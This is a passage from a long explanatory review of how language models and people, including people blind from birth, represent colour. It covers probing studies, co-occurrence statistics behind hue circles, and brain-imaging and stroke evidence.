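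Models trained on text learn these codes. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code for a web page contains colour codes close to ordinary writing about what the page shows. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) asked three open models to describe #9B081A. The descriptions included "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", percentages that are correct to within about a point.

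Marjieh and colleagues tested this by replacing each code with the nearest standard colour name, such as "azure", "lawn green" or "amber". GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. Pictures of the colours gave 0.77, and lists of words that people associated with each colour gave 0.53. So GPT-4 can reproduce human ratings without the codes, although they may help a little. Arithmetic on the codes also matches human ratings less closely than GPT-4 does. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a correlation of only 0.60 between human ratings and distances in red, green and blue. It also reports that GPT-4's colours, unlike those distances, could mostly be matched to people's without labels.

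Colour naming depended more on the form of the code. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hexadecimal codes of the 330 Munsell chips and a choice of 15 names. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4's agreement with English speakers was 0.59, while two groups of English speakers tested in different ways agreed with each other at about 0.74. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues into *siniy* (darker) and *goluboy* (lighter), as Russian speakers do. But its naming got worse when the team wrote the same colours as CIELAB coordinates, which are much rarer on the web. It had evidently learned to name hexadecimal codes rather than colours in any notation.

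*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a GPT model could use the relations between colours rather than memorised pairs of names and codes. They showed the model 60 red-green-blue codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. They then reassigned the names to different codes while preserving the relations between them, and the model did just as well, at 36 per cent. It could not have memorised the reassigned pairs, so it was matching the relations between the names to the relations between the codes.

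### Names like "mysterious skyscape"

The 18 words in the 2021 study are among the easiest colour names. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used 953,522 pairs of colours and names from a website where anyone can name a colour, with names ranging from "red pine brown" to "mysterious skyscape". A linear map from names to colours did poorly for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and did worse as the names became more subjective.

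The same models did well at comparing colours. The team blanked out the comparative in sentences such as one saying that "rotten meat red" is darker than "ripe red pepper". Given about ten completed examples, a model often ranked the right word first out of 81, however subjective the colour names were. "Darker" and "lighter" are probably common answers, so the models may have got some right by guessing. Still, a model could know a good deal about how colours compare in lightness without being able to place them on a chart.

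Loyola and colleagues suggest that names like these may require grounding, but people could hardly identify one colour from "mysterious skyscape" either. Without a figure for how well sighted people could guess the colours from the names, a low score may reflect the vagueness of the names as much as the limits of the models.

### From layer to layer

A language model turns its stored embeddings, counted as layer 0, into activations through a series of layers. The last layer's output determines the next word. Researchers can measure how colours are arranged at every layer, and two studies that did this in 2026 found results that seem to conflict.

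Singh and Chopra gave four open models short prompts ending in a hexadecimal colour code, read the activations at the last token, and compared them with human ratings compiled by Marjieh and colleagues. In the first layers, the colours formed scattered clusters. By the early-middle layers, they formed a clear hue circle close to the human one, but by the last layers the circle had largely broken up. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, the match with the human ratings briefly recovered in the later layers before fading again. Singh and Chopra do not explain what causes these changes.

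*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used about 8,500 descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", along with a more figurative set. It averaged the activations over all the tokens in each description. The match with CIELAB was only about 0 to 0.2. It was highest somewhere in layers 0 to 6 and then typically fell by about 80 per cent. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7.

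Both ranges are values of centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from two similarity matrices for the same items, K and L. Centring subtracts from each entry the averages of its row and column and adds back the overall average, so that a general tendency to rate everything as similar drops out. CKA then treats each centred table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

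CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / √(ΣK̃ᵢⱼ² × ΣL̃ᵢⱼ²)

The result ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the centred tables are proportional (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

CKA can be misleading with few items. Suppose CIELAB gives red and orange a similarity of 0.8, and gives both a similarity of 0 to green. A model with the same similarities scores 1. A model that treats all three colours as equally different scores 0.81, and one that wrongly pairs orange with green scores 0.48. The scores are so high because every colour has a similarity of 1 to itself in both CIELAB and the model, and these guaranteed matches strongly affect the score when there are few colours. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or shuffling the items could even raise the uncorrected score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation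 Hypothesis* (2026) deals with this by comparing each score with those from shuffled data.

Loyola and colleagues used the uncorrected measure, but with thousands of descriptions the self-matches barely affect it, and their shuffled baselines were near zero. When they cut the English set to 122 descriptions, the peaks rose slightly, to between 0.20 and 0.26, and scores still declined towards the last layer. Model size made no obvious difference here, since Gemma-2 peaked at the same level with 2 billion weights as with 9 billion.

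The two studies gave the models different kinds of text. A hexadecimal code specifies three exact amounts, which a model may work out in its early-middle layers, whereas "dark green" specifies no amounts and covers a wide range of colours. Singh and Chopra's human ratings also came from Ekman's lights, which differ mainly in hue, while the descriptions varied in lightness and saturation too. The score also depends on where researchers read the activations. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token, as Singh and Chopra did, the peak fell from 0.22 to 0.04 for Mistral-7B but rose from 0.21 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. Finally, a map can look like a circle at the best layer even if the score is modest, because a flat map leaves out whatever does not fit into two dimensions.

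Colour names can also produce a circle, without colour codes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) put ordinary colour names into sentences and obtained their embeddings from an OpenAI model designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. The names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. The researchers had first removed the duller and brighter colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers, so the loop only shows what a model can do with selected names.

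Within the English descriptions, the choice of words made a large difference. Loyola and colleagues separated those that contained a basic colour term from those that did not:

| Model | With a basic term: peak | With a basic term: last layer | Without: peak | Without: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
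| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

They take this to mean that basic terms bring out perceptual structure, but shared words may be a simpler explanation for much of it. "Dark green" and "bright green" share a word, so their averaged embeddings are similar, and they also name similar colours. That would produce some alignment even if the model did not represent green as closer to blue than to red. It would also explain why alignment for descriptions with a basic term peaks at layer 0 or 1, before the model has processed the words much.

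Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language across languages, but not one of colour perception. The comparison is somewhat uneven because two languages in the same layer of the same model can agree for reasons unrelated to colour, such as the length of the descriptions or the use of words for "light" and "dark", while CIELAB shares no such features with the model. The weak match with CIELAB is therefore better supported than the claim that the languages share a geometry of colour specifically.

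### What a probe can find and a model may not use

Loyola and colleagues also report 96.7 per cent accuracy on colour classification. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to read from Mistral-7B's activations at layer 6 whether a description named a warm or a cool colour. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Most of the English descriptions contain a basic colour term, so a probe could score well by learning whether "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue" are warm or cool. It could do this even if the model didn't represent orange as closer to red than to green, so the high accuracy is compatible with an alignment of 0.2.

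They argue that the two results are connected because accuracy is highest where alignment is highest. Their figures support this only weakly. On the English descriptions, Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0, not layer 6. Of the 120 correlations they calculated between measures of geometry and accuracy on colour tasks, 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 6.

A probe's high accuracy would not show that the model uses the distinction between warm and cool colours. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for warmth and one for grammar, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1. A probe could read warmth perfectly from the first layer, even though warmth has no effect on what the model does afterwards. This is possible because the probe has its own weights, which the researcher trains and which are not part of the model.

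In trained networks too, the activations from which a probe can read information are not always the ones that affect behaviour. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply nested a bracket was, but removing the part of the activations that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in networks that count objects in images, probes read the count well from some late activations that no longer influenced the answer, and poorly from some middle-layer activations that could change it.

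To find out whether a model uses its arrangement of colours, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using about 900 hexadecimal colour codes in Llama-3.1-8B. The colours lay on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness, and shifting the activations along it smoothly changed which colour name the model predicted. They did this at layer 19 of 32, with a prompt that led up to the colour's name, so a model may keep the arrangement through more layers when it is about to name a colour.

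## Why would word statistics contain the shape of colour space?

The simplest explanation of the match between language models' colour words and CIELAB is that words for similar colours appear in similar contexts. Writers use both "red" and "orange" near "sunset" and "embers", and both "blue" and "green" near "sea". A system that records only which words occur together would therefore also record some information about how similar the colours are.

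### From counts to embeddings

The usual measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) and P(j) are the shares of words in the text that are i and j, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. Suppose "red" is one word in 2,000 and "orange" is one in 10,000. If words were placed at random, the two would make up one nearby pair in 20 million. If they make up one pair in 5 million instead, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 4, or 1.39.

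Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, learns embeddings by distinguishing pairs of words that occurred together from random pairs. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) recounts how Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that the program thereby factorises a table of PMI values. It looks for a list of numbers for each word such that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives their PMI. (Strictly, each word gets two lists, one for itself and one for its role as a neighbour.) *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports that GloVe, another popular method, does essentially the same.

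PMI has an awkward feature, which is that it is minus infinity for words that never occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close substitute that stays between −2 and 2:

| How often the pair occurs, compared with chance | PMI | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
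| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Four times as often | 1.39 | 1.20 |

An embedding gives each word far fewer numbers than there are words in the vocabulary, so it can't reproduce the whole table. It keeps the strongest patterns, which are the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word. Multiplying the table by this list gives the same list scaled by a constant. This constant is the eigenvalue, and it measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A word's coordinate on each pattern is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

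### Six hues

Red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta lie in that order around the colour circle. Suppose each entry in the table depends only on how many steps apart its two hues are, with 1 for a hue and itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.2 for hues two steps apart and 0 for opposites. Red's row is then 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.6, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

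The hues are 60 degrees apart, and the cosines of their angles are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying red's row by this list gives

1 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4

which is 1.4 times red's own cosine. The other five rows also return 1.4 times the cosine of their hue, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.4. The sines of the angles form another, with the same eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, 2.6, belongs to a pattern with the same number for every hue, which cannot tell hues apart. The other three eigenvalues are all 0.2, and they belong to patterns that rise and fall more than once around the circle.

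After scaling each eigenvector to length 1, the pair at 1.4 gives these coordinates:

| Hue | Cosine coordinate | Sine coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.68 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Green | −0.34 | 0.59 |
| Cyan | −0.68 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.34 | −0.59 |
| Magenta | 0.34 | −0.59 |

The six points lie on a circle in hue order, though the table contained no angles. Dropping the three weakest patterns loses very little. The remaining three numbers per hue give similarities of 0.90, 0.67, 0.20 and −0.03 for hues zero, one, two and three steps apart, close to the original 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

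The circle also depends on neighbours occurring together more than opposites do, but writers often pair contrasting colours, as in "red and green" at Christmas. If the entries were 1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 instead, opposites would occur together more than any other two colours. The pair of patterns at 1.4 would then go round twice, putting red and cyan at the same point.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues proved the general result. If the table entry for two words depends only on the distance between them, and the words are evenly spaced around a cycle, their coordinates are sines and cosines. How quickly the entries fall with distance affects only the size of each wave. When they fall exponentially, and there are many words, the wave that goes round n times has size

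aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²)]

Here σ sets how slowly the entries fall with distance, where the whole cycle has length 2. When σ is 0.5, the wave that goes round twice is a little over half the size of the wave that goes round once. The first two coordinates therefore trace a circle, and the third bends it into a saddle shape. A sequence with two ends, such as the years, gives an open curve instead.

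They tested this on the English Wikipedia by counting how often its 25,000 most common words appeared within 16 words of each other. How often two months appeared together depended almost entirely on the interval between them, and the months' embeddings formed a ring. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of Wikipedia articles cover. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns varied gradually across the map. The months and years formed similar shapes inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so this resemblance is the evidence that the explanation extends to language models.

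In an experiment that bears closely on colour, Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a ring in the right order. The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so months that share seasonal words end up close together. Ten such words, added to the 12 months, were enough to restore the ring, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to disturb patterns that involve thousands of words. An embedding with one dimension per word would have had enough dimensions to reproduce the zeros.

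If colour works the same way, embeddings can place "red" and "orange" near each other even if the two words never appear together, because both appear with words like "embers", "rust" and "autumn leaves". *Learning about color from language* reports that embeddings contain associations of this kind, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that images and text share this pattern because they record the same events in the world and so inherit the same co-occurrences. The researchers counted which colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, made a PMI table from the counts and used it to draw a map. The map roughly matched both CIELAB and the layout from language models. But nearby pixels often belong to one surface under slightly different light, and people seldom describe shading. The argument also assumes that each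 kind of record captures every event exactly, which writing does not do.

### Why the representations curve

Karkada and colleagues explain where a ring could come from. Modell and colleagues, whose loop of colour names was discussed earlier, ask what distances along such a ring would mean. They treat a concept such as colour as a set of values with distances between them, for instance hues on a circle. They assume that each value has its own direction in the model's space and that this direction changes smoothly with the value, so a cycle of hues must form a closed loop, though the loop may be bent. They also assume that, for values close together, the similarity of their directions depends only on how far apart the values are. Distance along the loop is then proportional to distance between the hues, although straight-line distance across the loop may mean nothing.

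Placing colours along a curve is useful to a network because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. If red, yellow and green lie in that order on an arc, a weighted sum can be highest for yellow. This is impossible on a straight line, where any weighted sum would rise or fall steadily from red to green.

The second assumption held up well for dates of the year, where the correlation between distance along the loop and days apart was 0.97. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the correlation reached 0.99, but only after the team assumed that the model places recent years further apart. They call the match for colours only "weakly plausible", so the order of the hues is better supported than their spacing.

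### Do colour words meet the assumption?

Karkada and colleagues list the colour wheel among their cyclic domains, but they did not measure how often colour words occur together. The fit would probably be worse than for months, because a hue circle leaves out lightness and saturation, and hue names are not evenly spaced around it. Uneven spacing does not necessarily prevent a fit, since the states are unevenly spaced too, but it means the exact formulas do not apply.

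Uneven word frequency does less harm than uneven topics. If "orange" were ten times rarer but still appeared alongside the same words in the same proportions, both P(i, j) and P(i)P(j) would fall tenfold and the PMI would not change, although counts of rare pairs would be less reliable. Colour names also vary by topic. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) found that the names of car colours cluster on blue and the neutrals, and those of cosmetics on the reds. A page about lipstick will mention several reds and hardly any greens, so two reds occur together more often than two greens the same distance apart in colour space. Taste may have a similar effect. *Harmonious Color Pairings* (2025) found that people's liking for a pair of hues depends on the hues themselves as well as the angle between them.

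Fixed phrases also distort the counts. "Red tape" links "red" to paperwork, and no comparable phrase does this for "orange". The month of May causes a similar problem because "may" is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they worked out the axes for their word embeddings. In Gemma, the distortion faded once the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, so a language model can probably also use context to distinguish "red tape" from "red paint".

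Abdou and colleagues found that colour words with many fixed uses matched CIELAB less well, even after they allowed for word frequency. Colour words that described a wider variety of things matched better. Words that occurred more often in sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" matched no better, though such sentences might seem the best source of information about colour. The team also tried raw PMI values as embeddings, which is the most direct test of co-occurrence for colour. These embeddings had rank correlations with CIELAB of only 0.11 to 0.17, and only the highest was statistically significant. Comparing whole embeddings is a harsh test, but the results show no sign of a symmetry as clean as the months'.

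A clear hue circle in a large model wouldn't prove that the circle came from word co-occurrence. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports that most of the seven models tested arrange stars and constellations on a sphere, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees at best. It leaves open whether co-occurrence explains this arrangement. When asked directly for coordinates, one model placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within a degree, so it had learned the positions far more precisely than the sphere represents them. It may have built the sphere from those learned positions, and a model could likewise build a hue circle from hexadecimal colour codes.

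### What people leave unsaid

People tend to mention the unusual and omit the obvious, which is called reporting bias. For example, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, studied the effect of reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious unsaid. They asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with mentions of those objects in books. A colour word came just before the noun in 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20 per cent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. The colour mentioned most often in the books was correct for only 44 per cent of the single-colour objects. For these objects, the output of language models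 of the time correlated more strongly with the books (0.63 on average) than with people's answers (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

Larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave four sizes of GPT-3 the single-colour objects, with five worked examples in each prompt:

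| Source of the answer | Right colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, about 0.35 billion weights | 20% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, about 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, about 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 82% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

As the models grew, they at first matched both the books and people more closely. The largest model then matched people more closely still, but the books slightly less. It may have learned from evidence that the counts miss, because Paik's team counted only colour words just before the noun. As Liu and colleagues point out, writers may state the usual colour outright in a longer passage, and may avoid "green" in sentences about what most bananas are like.

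Reporting bias probably distorts the relations between colours less than it distorts facts about objects. It could lead a model to treat green as the usual colour of bananas, but "green" and "yellow" would still both occur with "banana", and that shared context makes the model represent the two words more similarly, whichever is more common. The object test can't show whether this happens, because a model could pass it by memorising a list of objects and their colours, without representing yellow as closer to green than to purple.

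## What do people blind from birth know about colour, and how does the brain hold it?

The philosopher John Locke believed that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. In 1690 he described a blind man who likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. As Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Locke also imagined a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and says so, but believes that "yellow" describes how marigolds feel. This person would say something true about marigolds but misunderstand what sort of property yellow is.

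Blind children do not seem to make this mistake. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical things and that only the eyes can detect them. This suggests she did not take "yellow" for a texture, which she would have expected to feel with her hands. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. One child can't show how common such knowledge is.

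Sighted people also link colours to sounds, as in the comparison of scarlet to a trumpet. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked sighted people and people blind from birth to match tones of different pitch to named colours. In both groups, the chosen pitch varied consistently with the colour. The two groups' choices were similar, except that the blind participants did not distinguish red from green.

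Blind people do well on some kinds of colour knowledge and badly on others. A person could have one kind without another. She could know that colours are visible properties but little else about them. She might know that orange is close to red but not that carrots are orange, or know neither and still understand why all stop signs are the same colour.

### Which colours are alike

Roger Shepard, who had recovered the hue circle from Ekman's ratings, later worked with the psychologist Lynn Cooper to compare how sighted people and people blind from birth judged the similarity of all 36 pairs of nine colour names. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) describes an early report of the work, with 14 sighted people and six blind from birth. The sighted people's judgements produced a hue circle, while the blind people's produced only two clusters, warm colours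 and cool colours, and varied a good deal from person to person. The published account, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), reports that every blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

Shepard and Cooper also tested colour-blind people. Their rankings from colour names alone gave the usual circle, but when they saw the colours, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They had evidently learned from other people that red and green are far apart, although the two looked alike to them.

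Marmor repeated the ranking task with more people: 16 students blind since before they were six months old, 16 who had lost their sight at an average age of about 15, and 16 who were sighted. This time all three groups produced a circle. The early-blind group's circle matched the sighted group's, except that it swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the early-blind students agreed with one another much less. Their shared map accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their rankings, compared with 72 per cent for the late-blind group and 79 per cent for the sighted. It accounted for more than half of the variation in only seven of the 16 early-blind students, and for 8 per cent in one.

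Marmor suggests that six people may have been too few to show the range of what blind people know. Her own participants were all students, and in both the blind and sighted groups, those with higher verbal IQs fitted their group's map better. Some of the variation therefore probably reflects skill at ranking 36 cards rather than knowledge of colour. She also told everyone to treat colours as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through grey into black. This instruction may have helped people who had no rule of their own.

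Five of the early-blind students said they had used the spectrum or a colour wheel and ten said they had not, but the two groups' circles were about equally good, so memorising the rainbow does not explain the result. The students said they had learned about colour from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on what to wear. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) reports that Saysani and colleagues (2018) also obtained the typical colour wheel from blind people's similarity ratings. It is therefore fairly clear that a person can learn the hue circle from language, though many blind people learn only part of it.

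Marmor's early-blind students knew how colour names relate to one another, but she expected that they would not be able to point to the things the names refer to if they suddenly gained sight.

### Which colour things are

Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They recorded how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile and correlated the results. They also measured how consistently sighted people described their piles, on a scale from 0 (no two people used the same words) to 1 (everyone used the same words).

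| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Consistency of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Sighted people sorted the polar bear, sheep and swan into a white pile, and the pig and flamingo into a pink one. The blind group's piles showed no such pattern. Blind people did worst on colour, but they should have done best on it if they learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because sighted people described colour most briefly and consistently.

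Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. About half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. This reasoning works fairly well for shape and texture but poorly for colour, because distantly related animals such as polar bears, sheep and swans can all be white. When blind participants sorted animals into piles by colour, their piles correlated slightly with how closely the animals were related (0.21), while sighted participants' piles did not (0.03).

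The evidence against learning from descriptions is weaker than it looks, because the consistency score measures how easily people can describe an animal's colour when asked, not how often they mention it. The earlier figures on reporting bias show that writers seldom mention a colour that everyone knows, so blind people may hear little about the colours of animals. Kim and colleagues considered this explanation but knew of no evidence for it.

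They also could not rule out an explanation from Locke. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word with a remembered white, while a person blind from birth can only link two words, which may be harder to remember. But the same should apply to fruit, and Ostarek and Bottini report that blind people know the typical colours of fruit and vegetables fairly well. They suggest that this knowledge is more useful, since a green banana is not ripe, whereas people rarely need to know the colour of a panda. What blind people know about a thing's colour probably depends more on how much they hear about it and how much it matters to them than on their having no memory of seeing colour.

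### What colours are for

Blind people do much better on questions about why things have the colours they do. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer, Manrara and Bedny asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. They asked about natural things, such as lemons; manufactured things whose colour makes little difference to their use, such as cars; and manufactured things whose colour matters to their use, such as stop signs.

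Blind participants agreed with one another far less than sighted participants did about the colours of particular objects. But both groups judged that two lemons would probably be the same colour, that two stop signs would be too, and that two cars might well differ. When the objects were real, blind participants distinguished somewhat less sharply than sighted ones between natural things and things like cars. This difference disappeared for invented objects, whose colours nobody could have seen. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that participants could make these judgements about new objects from their category alone.

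The stop signs are better evidence of an understanding of colour than the comparison of lemons with cars. Expecting lemons to share a colour may only reflect knowing that natural things of one kind tend to be alike in most respects. The researchers had other people rate how much colour matters to the function of 20 manufactured objects. Participants tended to expect objects with higher ratings to be more uniform in colour, and this correlation was about as strong for blind people (0.60) as for sighted people (0.55). Answering this way requires knowing which objects depend on their colour to work.

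Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) found similar agreement about how many colours an object has. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people about 60 manufactured objects. Having many colours serves the maker's purpose for half of the objects, such as fairy-tale books and fruit sweets, but not for the other half, such as instruction manuals and painkillers. Blind and sighted participants both expected more colours in the first half and explained this by what the makers intended, and the two groups' estimates were highly correlated. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates.

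### Is red heavier than yellow?

People also agree on associations that seem to have no practical use. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 46 sighted people and 46 blind people which colour is heavier, red or yellow. The blind people had lost their sight before the age of three and had no visual memory of colour. The reported statistics imply that 42 of the sighted people and 31 of the blind people chose red. Both majorities were larger than chance would predict, and the sighted majority was larger than the blind one by a statistically significant margin.

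The weaker preference among blind people does not seem to come from careless answers. When asked whether a boulder is sweet or sour, 38 of them chose sour, compared with 32 of the sighted people. Barilari and colleagues conclude that people can learn the association between red and weight from language alone, but that seeing colours may strengthen it. Sighted people may also have heard or read more about colours, so the gap need not come from what red looks like.

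Men with red-green colour blindness also associate colours with similar emotions to those other men choose. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, asked 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men which of 20 emotions they associated with each of 12 colours. Some saw the colours' names and others saw patches of colour. With borderline cases left out, the two groups' associations correlated at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches. The severity of a man's colour blindness did not predict his answers.

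Purple was the exception, with correlations between the groups of 0.07 for the name and 0.09 for the patch. Men with normal colour vision gave fairly similar answers for the word "purple" and a purple patch (a correlation of 0.69), but colour-blind men did not (0.26). Because the groups also differed over the word, how the patch looked at the time cannot fully explain the difference. The team found no particular emotion that accounted for it. Each group had only 24 to 31 men, so the exception may not appear in a larger sample.

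The evidence on blind people is more limited. In *Consensus Paper*, Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which 12 people blind from birth rated colours much as sighted people did on many emotional scales, though with large individual differences. In *Non-visual colour*, Jonauskaite, Gierlinger and colleagues (2025) interviewed totally blind people and one person who sees no colour. All of them associated colours with objects and emotions and had colour preferences. They valued colour as a way to take part in the sighted world, but those who had never seen it found it more abstract and not very important in their personal lives.

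### Two codes for one colour

Blind people might still understand colours through their other senses, as the man with the trumpet seemed to. Each person might have their own associations, such as red with a loud sound or a hot surface. Ostarek and Bottini argue that such associations should involve the brain's sensory areas. They describe two experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for colour knowledge. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

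In one study, sighted people and people blind from birth judged how similar pairs of colour words were. A brain region usually responds less to the second of two items if it encodes them as similar, so the researchers looked for regions where the response depended on how similar the colours were. They found this in part of the V4 complex in the visual cortex in sighted people, but in language-related areas of the upper temporal lobe (at the side of the brain) in blind people.

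The other experiment used the typical colours of fruit and vegetables and compared similarity matrices. In both groups, fruits of similar colours produced similar patterns near the front of the upper temporal lobe. In V4, this happened only in sighted people.

The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and colleagues take such results to mean that the brain can store the same fact about colour in two codes. One comes from seeing, and the brain holds it in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain towards the back that includes areas responsive to colour. The other comes from language and is held in the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe. On this theory, sighted people have both codes and people blind from birth have only the one from language. Imaging work by Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues fits this view. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people blind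 from birth, "red" produced responses in the same areas as "justice", although he thought the question was far from settled.

The theory depends mainly on the experiment with fruit and vegetables. The experiment with colour words found no language-based code in sighted people, who should have it according to the theory. They may have relied on visual images for that task, or the code may have been too weak to detect. The absence of a visual code in blind people is similarly uncertain, since fMRI can miss patterns that differ from person to person. fMRI also only records activity, so neither experiment shows that people need either code to know that a banana is yellow.

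### The stroke study

Brain damage can provide better evidence about which codes people need. If sighted people have two codes, the visual one might be enough alone, or it might depend on its connection to the language areas. Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Bi, tested this in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* (2025), which compared 33 stroke patients with 35 healthy people of similar age and education. The strokes were in the left half of the brain in 18 patients, the right half in 11 and both halves in four. The team chose patients whose strokes had largely spared the ventral visual cortex, so that a weak colour code there would probably not be due to damage to that area.

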